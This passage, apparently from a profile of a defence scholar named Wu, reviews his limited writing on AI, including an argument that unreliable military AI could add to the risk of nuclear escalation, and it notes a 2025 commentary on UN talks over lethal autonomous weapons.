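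Wu comes closest to AI governance in his work on India. A 2022 article on his author page at the Lowy Institute argues that AI could add to the risk of nuclear war. Unreliable systems might give false warnings or respond wrongly to a supposed threat. Cyber and AI-driven attacks would also leave leaders less time to decide, so they might rely more on algorithms. A crisis could spread quickly from civilian or conventional military systems to nuclear ones. In a related 2023 paper in the journal Defence Studies, Basrur and Wu include AI with cyber weapons, missile defence and space among the technologies that could cause such escalation.

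This is a more serious treatment of AI than the half-sentence in *Pokemon Warfare*, but AI is only one of several technologies it covers. The Lowy article urges Indian policymakers to stop neglecting the nuclear risks but does not propose specific limits on military AI.

Wu was also due to speak about future air defence at a conference in Singapore in May 2019. The agenda from the organiser, Defence IQ, included the question of how rapid developments in drones would change short-range air defence, but not his answer.

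Only about five of his more than 110 publications clearly deal with AI or autonomous machines: the robots article, the two on Industry 4.0 and the two on India. None is about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. None proposes rules for AI either, although the Lowy article calls for a government to pay attention to the dangers of AI.

In a December 2025 commentary for RSIS, Wu's former school, Mei Ching Liu of the Military Transformations Programme urges more Southeast Asian states to join United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Liu explains that the definition chosen there could determine whether new rules cover weapons these states already own. The working definition is much the same as the one in the 2015 open letter. It would exclude robots that a soldier steers and fires, but might include those that Wu expected soldiers only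 to monitor.
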